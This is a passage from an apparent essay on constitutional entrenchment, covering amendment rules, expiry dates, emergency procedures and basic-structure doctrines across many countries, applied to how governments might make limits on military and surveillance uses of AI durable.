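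Tsebelis also expected, and found, that countries with rigid constitutions rarely amend them, while those with flexible ones may amend them often or hardly at all, since being able to amend a constitution easily doesn't give a country a reason to do so. He asked specialists on each country to rate how important its amendments were, and the pattern was stronger for important amendments. This matters for abusive changes because they are rarely trivial.

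The results of other studies conflict. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* lists six that found fewer amendments under rigid rules, including those by Lutz and Tsebelis, and four that found no effect. On balance, harder procedures probably reduce amendments in democracies, though politics matters more. None of these figures separates abusive amendments from useful ones. A country with few amendments may have stopped several power grabs, or it may be stuck with rules that nearly everybody wants to replace.

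### Why the indices disagree

The results are mixed partly because scholars disagree about which constitutions are hard to amend. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the existing indices, only three pairs correlated above 0.5, and one pair correlated negatively. For example, *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* describes a ranking that puts Germany level with the United States at the top, but Tsebelis gives Germany a score of 0.864, slightly below average.

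Germany requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers to amend its constitution. A scholar who looks mainly at the size of the majority will rate that as very difficult. Tsebelis, however, gives a second chamber weight only to the extent that its party make-up differs from that of the first, and Germany's two chambers were fairly similar when he measured them in 2013.

Constitution writers tend to use large majorities and extra approving bodies as substitutes for each other. Tsebelis reports that 89% of countries where a single body approves amendments require at least a two-thirds vote, compared with 63% where two bodies must approve and 52% where three must. An index that measures only majorities will therefore understate how hard amendment is in countries with several bodies, and one that counts only bodies will overstate it. Some indices include the actual rate of amendment, so they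 can't be used to test whether difficulty affects that rate.

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that countries are less likely to replace a constitution that is easier to amend, except when it is extremely flexible. Albert, interviewed for The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, gives their average lifespan for a constitution as 19 years worldwide and 43 in democracies.

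Tsebelis doubts that flexible constitutions last longer, partly because the research behind that claim measured flexibility by how often countries amended their constitutions and partly because it included dictatorships. The oldest democratic constitutions don't settle the question. Of nine that have lasted more than a century, he classes three as rigid, including that of the United States, and six as flexible, including those of Norway and Britain. But it is plausible that a government that can't fix one bad clause may throw out the whole law, including the clauses that worked, and that would be a problem for AI rules.

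### Why a legislature usually can't bind the next one

Ordinary statutes are much harder to entrench than constitutional rules. If Congress passed a law on autonomous weapons that required a two-thirds vote for repeal, the next Congress could almost certainly repeal it by a simple majority. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot limit a later one's power over general legislation.

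Such a clause offers little protection, as Britain showed in 2019. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act of 2011 required two-thirds of the House of Commons, or 434 members, to vote for an early election. On 28 October the government got only 299 votes. The next day it introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the act. The bill needed only an ordinary majority, and the election took place that December.

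Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the traditional view in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that nothing in the US Constitution forbids a legislature from entrenching its statutes and that courts should enforce entrenchment clauses. They pointed out that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money or signing contracts, and they found it odd to object only when legislatures do so openly. *Fletcher* itself partly supports them, because the Court held that Georgia could not take back land that an earlier legislature had sold.

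John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport replied in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003) that a law should require a supermajority to repeal only if an equally large supermajority passed it. They seem to have the better argument on AI. Under Posner and Vermeule's approach, a party with 51% of the votes could authorise the government to monitor its critics with AI and then require two-thirds to withdraw the permission. Their rule would prevent that, although it would not have stopped Fidesz, which had two-thirds when it passed its cardinal laws.

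A legislature can bind its successors if a higher law says so. Lawyers call a requirement about how a law is passed, rather than what it may contain, a "manner and form" rule. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales in Australia made it illegal to abolish its upper house without a referendum. In 1930 a new government tried to abolish the house with the approval of both houses but no referendum. The courts stopped it, and in 1932 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal, agreed with them in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan*. A British statute of 1865, which ranked above the state's own laws, required the state to follow whatever manner and form its existing law laid down.

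That statute covered only laws about the legislature's own constitution, powers and procedure, so it probably would not have protected a limit on police drones. Congress has no equivalent for any subject, short of a constitutional amendment.

### What the Senate's 60 votes do instead

The US Senate's rules of debate make statutes harder to repeal. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 senators, so 41 can usually keep a bill from coming to a vote. In July 2026, the Democratic minority blocked the defence bill.

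The 60-vote practice protects every statute equally. Passing the Senate committee's draft on autonomous weapons would normally take 60 votes, and so would repealing it once it became law. Because most limits on government AI are still in directives and memoranda, the practice currently does more to keep new limits from becoming law than to protect old ones.

The practice is also less secure than the Senate's written rules suggest. Under those rules, ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of the senators voting, but in November 2013 the Democratic majority got around that requirement. The presiding officer ruled that ending debate on a nomination still took 60 votes, and the majority overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48. After that, a simple majority could end debate on most nominations. Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. The wording of the rule didn't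 change either time. A majority that wanted to repeal a limit on AI badly enough could use the same method to end the 60-vote requirement for ordinary bills.

### Which voting rules survive a vote

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives a model for predicting when people will vote to change a voting rule. Each person has some probability of favouring change in a future vote and ranks thresholds by how often each would give them the outcome they want. A threshold of *s* votes is "self-stable" if no other threshold would get *s* votes to replace it.

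Suppose six people in a group of ten almost always want change and four almost never do. The six would like a threshold of four votes, and the four would like eight. A simple majority of six votes wouldn't last, because the six would use it to lower the threshold to four. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, meaning that too few members would vote to replace them. Some groups have no self-stable threshold, and their members would keep voting to replace whichever one they had.

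This gives groups a reason to use a separate, stricter rule for changing the voting rule. Barbera and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary business is always stable if changing it takes unanimity. The more common combination, a simple majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for changing the rule, is stable only if opinion isn't too lopsided. It is unstable in one of their examples because 11 of 16 members are eager for change, about the share of seats Fidesz won in 2010.

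They describe the Senate as requiring 60% for ordinary business and 67% to change that rule. Since 2013, a bare majority has in effect been enough to change it. They call a similar arrangement in California "inherently unstable". School bonds there needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot measure could change that requirement with a simple majority. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% with Proposition 39, which passed with 53.4% and so would have failed under its own threshold.

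Like the nine-approver example, the model assumes people decide independently, which is unrealistic for party politics. It also doesn't show which stable rule is best, since a rule can last because some people benefit from it.

### Why the amendment rule has to cover itself

In effect, a rule is only as hard to change as the easiest rule that controls it. A simple majority could get around California's two-thirds requirement by removing the requirement first. Similarly, two-thirds of Hungary's parliament could delete the four-fifths clause. Barbera and Jackson avoid this problem by assuming that the stricter rule also governs changes to itself.

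A New South Wales law required a referendum either to abolish the state's upper house or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. If it had covered only abolition, the government could have repealed the requirement one day and abolished the house the next.

Some philosophers have doubted whether a rule can govern its own amendment. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described this puzzle in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969). Suppose a clause requires a two-thirds vote to change any part of the constitution, including the clause itself. Two-thirds then vote to replace it with a clause that requires three-quarters. The new clause gets its authority from the old one but also contradicts it, and in logic a conclusion can't contradict the premise it follows from. Ross thought there must be a deeper, unwritten norm that requires people to obey the authority named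 in the clause until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). He thought the contradiction disappears once the clauses have dates, since the old one applies until the change and the new one afterwards. Peter Suber, in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), accepted that there is a contradiction but denied that it invalidates the amendment, because law depends on what people accept and not on formal deduction. Hart's answer seems good enough for anyone drafting a rule, and countries amend their amendment clauses without the legal system collapsing. Ross and Suber are still right that no clause can supply all of its own authority, since officials have to accept it.

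Drafters of an entrenched AI rule would need to protect its definitions and the rules for choosing approvers as strongly as the voting threshold. Otherwise, a leader who wants to get around the rule will probably try to change the definitions or selection rules first.

Self-protection also makes an error in the amendment rule very hard to fix. The Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to agree to any amendment, including amendments to this requirement. In 1781 Congress asked for the power to tax imports, and Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block it. The convention that met in 1787 to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead and declared that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states ratified it.

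## Delays, repeated votes and expiry dates

A waiting period delays even a party with enough votes to meet any voting threshold. In El Salvador, the ruling party removed the requirement to wait for a newly elected assembly. Governments can also set a date on which a rule or power ends unless someone renews it.

### What a delay buys

A delay gives opponents time to learn about a proposal and organise against it. In January 2023 Israel's government announced a plan to weaken the Supreme Court. After twelve weeks of mass protests, a general strike and threats by thousands of reservists not to report for duty, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended most of the plan. El Salvador's assembly approved and ratified unlimited re-election within hours, which left opponents no time to organise a similar response.

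A waiting period does little good if the proposal is secret. The US military approved its revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, so outsiders would have had nothing to object to during a three-month wait. A waiting period for the Pentagon's weapons directive would have to start when the department publishes a draft or gives the classified parts to Congress.

If the wait is long enough to include an election, voters can replace the people who proposed the change, but corrections also have to wait that long.

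### Sweden's two votes

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, can amend one of the country's four fundamental laws only by passing the same text twice, with an election in between. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the purpose is to leave time to reflect and work out the consequences. A proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, so a government can't introduce it in the last weeks of a campaign. El Salvador's old rule set no such deadline, so the first vote could come after the election.

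One Swedish amendment went through the whole procedure in 2026. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) records that the Riksdag first approved it on 20 May, a general election followed on 13 September, and the new Riksdag approved it again on 11 November, to take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment makes abortion a constitutional right, but also allows laws that strip some dual nationals of their citizenship. UA.News' *Sweden approves citizenship amendment for dual nationals* gives the second vote as 292 to 51, with only the Left Party and the Greens opposed. An election is an imprecise way to judge an amendment, because people are also voting on taxes and hospitals, and Swedes who disliked the citizenship change had only two parliamentary parties that opposed it.

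A week earlier the Riksdag had finally approved a stricter amendment rule, as Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar*. Both votes used to need only a simple majority. According to the Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts*, the first vote will need at least half of all members and the second at least two-thirds. A third of the members could already force an election-day referendum on a pending amendment, but ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy* notes that they have never done so.

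Sweden's procedure would have slowed Fidesz in Hungary but might not have stopped it. Fidesz was in opposition until the 2010 election, so it could not have won a first vote before then, and its new constitution would have had to wait for the 2014 election. Fidesz and its ally won just enough seats that year for a two-thirds majority, but under an election law they had rewritten. An election between two votes is a much weaker check if the government can change the election rules in the meantime.

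The length of the delay also depends on luck. The abortion amendment took less than six months from first vote to second, but a proposal that just missed the nine-month deadline would normally have had to wait until 2030, which is far too long for most rules on AI. The Riksdag can change the main provisions of the Riksdag Act, which ranks just below the fundamental laws, without this wait if three-quarters of those voting, and more than half of all members, agree in a single vote. A similar shortcut would suit technical AI rules, since there is little to gain from holding a correction that nearly everyone supports until after an election. It would be dangerous in a parliament like El Salvador's, where one party has nine-tenths of the seats.

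### No amendments during an emergency

Some constitutions stop the amendment process when people are most likely to be frightened or unable to protest. Spain's constitution forbids starting an amendment in wartime or during a state of alarm, emergency or siege. Belgium's forbids starting or continuing one in wartime, or when parliament cannot meet freely on Belgian territory. Brazil's bars all amendments during a state of defence, a state of siege or a federal intervention, in which the national government takes over some of a state's powers.

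Hungary had no ban like Brazil's. Fidesz redefined "public funds" in 2020 and widened the emergency clause in 2022, both times under a state of danger that the government had declared because of the pandemic. Such a ban would have delayed both changes.

The bars can also block amendments that have nothing to do with the emergency. In February 2018, Brazil's President Michel Temer put an army general in charge of public security in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The intervention lasted until the end of the year, and meanwhile Congress could not pass his pension reform, which required an amendment. Temer was short of votes for it anyway, but a president could declare an emergency in order to stop an amendment that would limit him.

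### Expiry dates on permissions and prohibitions

Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years, but an expiry date tightens the rules when the law is a permission and loosens them when it is a prohibition. Suppose a country generally bans police from using face recognition in public, and parliament permits it for two years. When the permission ends, the police must stop until the government wins another vote. If the use had instead been legal and parliament had banned it for two years, the police could start when the ban ended, and the people who wanted to keep the ban would have to win the vote.

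Blocking a renewal is usually much easier than repealing a law. In the US, a majority of either house, 41 senators or a presidential veto can usually block a renewal. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a rule that needs renewing every two years has only a 66% chance of lasting ten years. If that rule banned government surveillance, there would be a 34% chance that people lost its protection without anyone voting to repeal it.

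The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" expired in September 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because Congress did not renew it. Some federal AI rules have the same weakness. Congress required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but only for five years, so that duty will lapse around the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it.

An expiry date on a permission protects people only if the activity is illegal without that permission. No US statute generally forbids autonomous weapons, so a permission to use them that expired after two years might change nothing. For the expiry date to matter, Congress would first have to ban the weapons and then allow exceptions for limited periods.

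### Armies on short authority

Britain and the US have long used expiry dates to control their armies. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament began to authorise military discipline for about a year at a time. It now passes an armed forces act every five years, and both houses approve keeping it in force each year in between. The 2021 act allowed these renewals only until the end of 2026. If the legislation lapsed, commanders would lose their legal power to punish soldiers who disobeyed.

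The US Constitution forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* No. 26 that this would force legislators to debate regularly whether to keep an army and to vote on it in public.

Both limits work mainly because soldiers need pay and discipline. In 1904 the US Solicitor General concluded that the two-year limit doesn't cover the equipment an army uses, and in 1948 the Attorney General relied on that opinion to allow longer funding for military aircraft. Congress could presumably fund autonomous weapons for more than two years too. Such weapons would also keep working if the law on military discipline lapsed. To make authority over an army of machines expire regularly, a legislature would have to put a time limit on the permission to operate them.

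### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages Americans send to those targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. Congress enacted the section in 2008 with an expiry date and has repeatedly extended it.

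The deadline in 2026 was originally 20 April. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that the House rejected a five-year extension and then an 18-month one before passing a ten-day extension shortly after 2 a.m. House leaders had blocked a vote on requiring warrants, which had failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024. Congress then moved the deadline to June. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Some Democrats who strongly supported the programme had turned against renewal because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence.

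Section 702 was automatically repealed the next day, but the surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. When the orders end in March 2027, agencies will generally need a separate order for each target. Two senior Republican senators have already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Congress had not renewed the section by early December.

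The expiry dates have had some effect. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Those figures may be too low. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected in March to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. By late October the administration was six weeks past the legal deadline for publishing that ruling, so the public was debating renewal without it.

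### How these devices fail

A majority can often avoid a delay by declaring a matter urgent. During the euro debt crisis of 2011, Spain's two main parties introduced a constitutional amendment on 26 August that gave debt payments priority in the budget. The lower house passed it a week later by 316 votes to 5, and it took effect on 27 September. Spain's bar on amendments during a formal emergency did not apply, because nobody had declared one. Rival parties agreed on the change, so it was hardly abusive, but a single party with enough votes could also use an urgent procedure.

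Renewal can also become routine, and an expiry date does little to restrain an official who can renew their own powers. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress mostly ignored this requirement.

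Attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill causes a different problem, because legislators may renew the power to save the rest of the bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to add the renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew it before his own party took control of Congress in January, because "it's going to be a very different 702" after that. More than two dozen advocacy groups opposed adding the renewal to any must-pass bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They argued that reform is more urgent because AI makes it cheaper than ever to analyse Americans' data at scale.

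The groups have a strong case, since an expiry date is meant to make legislators reconsider the power on its merits. But must-pass bills also contain useful limits. Congress used a defence bill to require the AI inventories, and the Senate committee put its draft rules on autonomous weapons in the current defence bill. If negotiators add the renewal of Section 702 to that bill, members may have to accept warrantless searches to get the weapons rules.

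### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review is less drastic than an expiry date, because the rule stays in force if nobody acts. The Pentagon took ten years to replace the first version of the weapons directive. The annual reviews that President Trump ordered for it could sooner correct definitions that no longer fit the software, tests designed for obsolete systems, and exemptions that have turned out to be too broad.

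Whoever drafts the revisions could use them to loosen the rule every year. An official might widen an exemption one year and drop a test the next, and each change would attract less attention than a repeal. The next review would then start from the weaker text.

It would be safer to separate reviewing a rule from changing it. In Britain, an independent reviewer with access to secret material reports every year on how the terrorism laws are working. Ministers must put the reports before Parliament, but the reviewer can't change the law. A similar reviewer for military AI could recommend corrections. The department could tighten the rule at once, but would have to publish any proposal to loosen it and wait a few months before adopting it. Some changes would be hard to classify. For example, a new definition of "autonomous weapon" might cover more drones but fewer missiles. The reviewer, not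 the department, should decide which changes have to wait.

### Emergency changes that lapse

Even a good delay can be dangerous in a war. Suppose a country's rules require an operator to confirm every drone strike over a live link, and an enemy learns to jam the link. The defence minister wants to let drones finish an attack on a vehicle that an operator has already selected. An emergency procedure could allow the change immediately but make it hard to keep.

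| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The minister signs the change, with written reasons, and it takes effect |
| 2 | The ministry publishes it, or gives any secret parts to a parliamentary committee |
| 21 | The old rule returns unless a majority of all members has confirmed the change |
| 111 | The old rule returns unless 60% of members vote for another 90 days |

The time limits and majorities roughly follow South Africa's constitution, under which a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that the required majority should keep rising, eventually to 80%. This would make it hard for a government to extend an emergency indefinitely, but it would also let a small minority end powers that the country still needed.

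Sweden's new crisis powers rely more on the Riksdag to end them. According to the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)*, it will be able to give the government special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis, by a qualified majority, and to revoke them at any time. Johansson (2026), in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*, reports criticism that this could enable future abuse of power. If the powers lapsed automatically, the government would have to win a new vote to keep them, so opponents would not need to organise a vote to end them.

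The rules must also prevent the minister from restarting the 21 days by signing the same change again. Brazilian presidents used to reissue temporary decrees repeatedly, sometimes for years, until a 2001 amendment limited each decree to 60 days with one extension and barred presidents from reissuing it in the same legislative session. The emergency procedure should not apply to the amendment rule, its definitions or the choice of approvers, because a leader could use even a brief change to any of these to make other changes permanent.

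Any orders issued under the change should lapse with it. Otherwise, they could outlast it by months, as the surveillance orders did after Section 702 expired. Operators would need to keep and test the drones' earlier settings so that they could restore them on day 21. They could schedule the restoration in software, much as a timelock schedules a change to a blockchain system.

Three weeks is still long enough to do serious harm. A government could use armed drones against a demonstration in a single night, and restoring the old rule afterwards would not undo the deaths. The emergency procedure therefore suits a rule about jammed links in wartime much better than a ban on using armed drones against the country's own citizens.

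## Unamendable clauses and courts that review amendments

Voting thresholds and delays let a change through once enough people have backed it for long enough, but an unamendable clause forbids certain changes however many people want them. Judges in several countries have gone further and struck down amendments that no clause expressly forbade, because they thought the changes would destroy the constitution rather than amend it.

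### Germany's eternity clause

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, after police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding. The vote was well over the two-thirds needed to amend the Weimar constitution, and the act let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from that constitution. Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, trace Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, to the experience of Weimar. The article bars any amendment that affects the country's division into states, the states' part in making laws, the protection of human dignity, or the basic principles of a democratic and federal state under law.

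Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under this clause. It came closest in two cases about surveillance. In 1970 it upheld an amendment that let the intelligence services tap telephones without telling the people concerned, and that replaced review by the courts with review by a body appointed by parliament. Three of the eight judges dissented. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that let police bug private homes, but it struck down much of the statute implementing it, because the statute didn't protect people's most intimate conversations as the unamendable principle of human dignity required.

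### The argument that the power to amend is delegated

Clauses like Germany's have become common. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) counts them in 17% of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. These figures don't show how often the clauses are enforced. El Salvador's constitution had one that protected alternation in the presidency, but the assembly abolished presidential term limits in an evening.

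Unamendable clauses look paradoxical because the power to amend a constitution seems to be the highest power in a legal system, and a later rule normally overrides an earlier one of the same rank. Roznai answers that an unamendable clause and a later amendment don't have the same rank. He builds on a distinction Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès drew during the French Revolution between the power to create a constitution, which belongs to the nation, and the powers that a constitution creates, such as those of a legislature.

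Roznai puts the power to amend between the two. The people exercise what he calls primary constituent power when they make a constitution. They then delegate a secondary power to some body, such as a parliament voting by two-thirds, which holds it as a trustee. A trustee has to follow the terms of the trust, so the body must respect any unamendable clause. The purpose of the trust is to amend the constitution, so the body exceeds its authority if it uses the power to replace the constitution, even if the text contains no unamendable clause.

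In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. The states never ratified it, but some scholars think nobody could have repealed it if they had. Roznai disagrees, arguing that a body with delegated power can't limit its own later use of that power. Under his theory, only the makers of a constitution can create an unamendable clause, so a party that wins two-thirds of the seats can't add one to make its AI policy permanent.

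Most unamendable clauses don't protect themselves, so one amendment can remove the clause and a second can then change what it protected. Portugal's 1976 constitution protected collective ownership of the means of production, but in 1989 parliament removed it from the list of protected principles. Nobody asked the court to review the change. Roznai thinks courts should treat every such clause as protecting itself, though he grants that a clever drafter would write this into the text. Portugal is an awkward example for him, since few people today would want judges to have kept socialism in the constitution.

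The theory is weakest where it moves from explicit limits to implied ones. Stone (2018), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, objects that this form of argument shows such limits are conceptually possible but can't fully justify the doctrine Roznai draws from it. A real trust has a document that sets out its terms, but implied limits have to be supplied by judges, who hold delegated power too.

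### How India's basic structure doctrine developed

India's constitution contains no unamendable clause. Parliament can amend most of it with a two-thirds vote of the members present in each house, if that is also a majority of all members. But the Supreme Court has held that amendments may not destroy the constitution's essential features. This rule, called the basic structure doctrine, grew out of a long dispute over land.

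According to the Supreme Court of India's *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu* (2007), landowners challenged laws that broke up large estates, and in 1951 Parliament responded by amending the constitution to create the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. The list began with 13 laws, all on land reform. The court twice upheld amendments of this kind, but in *Golaknath* (1967) it ruled six to five that Parliament could no longer use amendments to take away or reduce fundamental rights.

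Parliament reversed that ruling in 1971 with the 24th Amendment, which declared that the constitution's ban on laws violating rights did not apply to amendments. The 25th Amendment let legislatures override the rights to equality and to basic freedoms to pursue certain economic goals, and barred courts from asking whether a law that claimed to pursue those goals really did so.

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was already challenging the state's land laws, and his case became the test of these amendments. In April 1973 a bench of 13 judges overruled *Golaknath* by seven votes to six and upheld the 24th Amendment, which let Parliament amend fundamental rights. But the majority held that Parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure or framework". The court therefore struck down the part of the 25th Amendment that stopped courts from checking a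 law's stated purpose. Otherwise, a legislature could have escaped review by adding the right declaration to any law.

The judges didn't agree on what the basic structure included. One of them, H. R. Khanna, relied on the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had argued that a body set up under a constitution cannot change the pillars that support its own authority. Conrad later remarked, in a passage Roznai quotes, that the image of pillars almost has the force of an argument by itself. The image is appealing for that reason, but it is also weak because it can persuade readers without giving them a reason to agree.

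The government retaliated within days by passing over three senior judges from the majority and making A. N. Ray, one of the dissenters, chief justice.

The doctrine's first important use came in 1975. In June a court in Allahabad set aside Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for corrupt practices. While her appeal was pending, and with a state of emergency in force, Parliament passed the 39th Amendment. The amendment declared her election valid and the judgment against her void, and required the Supreme Court to decide the appeal accordingly. The court struck down these clauses for violating the basic structure, which protected its power to decide the case. It still upheld her election, because Parliament had also retroactively rewritten the election statutes that she had broken.

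In 1976 Parliament attacked the doctrine directly with the 42nd Amendment. One clause barred courts from questioning any constitutional amendment, and another stated that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. The 42nd Amendment also extended the 25th Amendment's exemption to laws pursuing any of the constitution's policy goals.

In *Minerva Mills Ltd. v. Union of India* (1980), the Supreme Court of India struck down all three changes. The majority reasoned that the constitution gave Parliament only a limited power to amend it, and that Parliament could not use that power to make it unlimited. The limit was itself part of the basic structure. The ban on review would have left rights worth little, because no court could enforce them. Since a government can present nearly any law as serving some policy goal, the wider exemption would have freed most legislation from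 the protections of equality and basic freedoms.

This reasoning would also have ruled out the two-step amendments in Hungary and El Salvador, where majorities used their amendment power to escape a limit on that power.

Governments kept adding laws to the Ninth Schedule, and by the mid-1970s it contained many that were unrelated to land reform, including one that allowed detention without trial. In *I.R. Coelho*, the court later held that people could challenge any law added after the *Kesavananda* judgment if it damaged the constitution's basic structure. A government could use a similar list to protect a statute on AI surveillance from legal challenge.

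The judicial appointments case of 2015 is much harder to defend. Since the 1990s a small group of senior judges, known as the collegium, had in effect chosen India's higher judges. The 99th Amendment replaced the collegium with a six-member commission that included senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons" (Supreme Court of India, 2015). A companion statute let any two members block a candidate, so the judges could no longer insist on their choice. Parliament had passed the amendment with almost no opposition, and more than half of the states had ratified it. The court struck down the amendment by four votes to one because it ended the judges' primacy in appointments, which the majority considered essential to judicial independence. SCC Online reports that the court restored the collegium and then invited suggestions for improving it.

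The majority had some reason for concern after what Indira Gandhi's government did in 1973. But the minister would have had only one vote in six, and the prime minister would have chosen the eminent persons jointly with the chief justice and the leader of the opposition. The amendment would not obviously have made the government harder to remove or check. The judges used a doctrine meant to protect democracy to keep their own control over appointments, and nobody else could overrule them.

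### Colombia, Kenya, Israel and the United States

In 2005 Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe stand for a second term. His supporters then collected millions of signatures for a referendum on allowing a third, and Congress approved it. In February 2010 the court blocked the referendum by seven votes to two. It found serious procedural faults, including illegal spending on the signature campaign, and held that the change would replace the constitution instead of amending it. The constitution staggered the terms of officials such as central bankers and judges so that no president could choose most of them, but a president who served 12 years could. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

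This is probably the doctrine's best result. The judges based their objection on a specific mechanism, and they acted before the vote, when the president was popular but still had to leave office on a fixed date.

Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine in March 2022. President Uhuru Kenyatta had backed a bill to create a prime minister and 70 more parliamentary constituencies, among dozens of other changes. Two lower courts held that the bill would alter the constitution's basic structure, and that only the people could do this, through civic education, public consultation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. The Supreme Court found these four steps unnecessary because the 2010 constitution already requires a referendum for changes to its most important parts. It still blocked the bill, on the narrower ground that the president had started it under a procedure reserved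 for ordinary citizens. A court that only enforces procedure can therefore block an important amendment, if the procedure contains enough requirements to enforce.

Israel has a series of Basic Laws in place of a single constitution, and parliament can change most of them by a simple majority. In July 2023 the governing coalition passed an amendment that barred courts from cancelling government decisions for being extremely unreasonable. The vote was 64 to none, with the opposition boycotting. The Supreme Court struck the amendment down on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the 15 judges agreed that they could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, so the split was mostly about whether this case was extreme enough. Two of the eight had already retired, and could vote only because Israeli law gives retired judges three months to finish their cases.

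The case for letting courts review amendments is stronger in Israel than in India because 61 of the Knesset's 120 members can rewrite a Basic Law in a few days. This particular ruling is harder to defend than review in general, since many democracies manage without such a broad power to review whether government decisions are reasonable.

American courts have mostly refused to intervene against constitutional amendments. The US Constitution's one permanent unamendable clause bars any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. In 1920 the Supreme Court rejected arguments that the Prohibition amendment went beyond the power to amend. In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939) it let Congress decide whether a state had ratified an amendment too late. The Court has never struck down an amendment. This restraint is less risky than it would be elsewhere because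 the US Constitution is hard to amend, and a president would need far more than one party's votes in Congress to pass an abusive amendment.

### Courts that removed the limits themselves

The idea that some parts of a constitution rank above others can also help a leader who controls the court. Nicaragua's constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. In 2009 judges loyal to President Daniel Ortega ruled that the ban violated his right to equality and so did not apply to him.

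Honduras had gone further than most countries to protect its limit of one presidential term. Under its constitution, the limit could not be amended, and officials who proposed changing it risked losing their posts. In 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court set these provisions aside, ruling that they violated political rights and free expression. Congress had replaced four of the chamber's five judges in 2012, when Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress. He was president of Honduras by the time of the ruling, and he won a second term in 2017.

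In February 2016, Bolivian voters narrowly rejected a constitutional amendment that would have let President Evo Morales stand again. In November 2017, the constitutional tribunal ruled that he could stand anyway because term limits conflicted with his human rights under a regional treaty.

None of these courts needed an amendment, so no voting threshold or waiting period applied. The Honduran case is especially discouraging for anyone drafting an AI rule, because the text was about as strict as possible. An unamendable clause gives the final decision to whoever interprets it, so it may protect less than an ordinary clause if a leader can choose the judges.

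### Pakistan replaces the reviewing court

In under a week, Pakistan's government used an amendment to change which court would review amendments. According to Zainab Malik's *Shifting the Scales* (2025), the law minister introduced the 27th Amendment in the Senate on 8 November 2025, and the Senate passed a revised draft two days later, with some independent and defecting opposition senators supplying the last votes for a two-thirds majority. The National Assembly approved it on 12 November by 234 votes to four, according to The Express Tribune's *Constitution rejigged 27th time* (2025), and the president signed it the next day.

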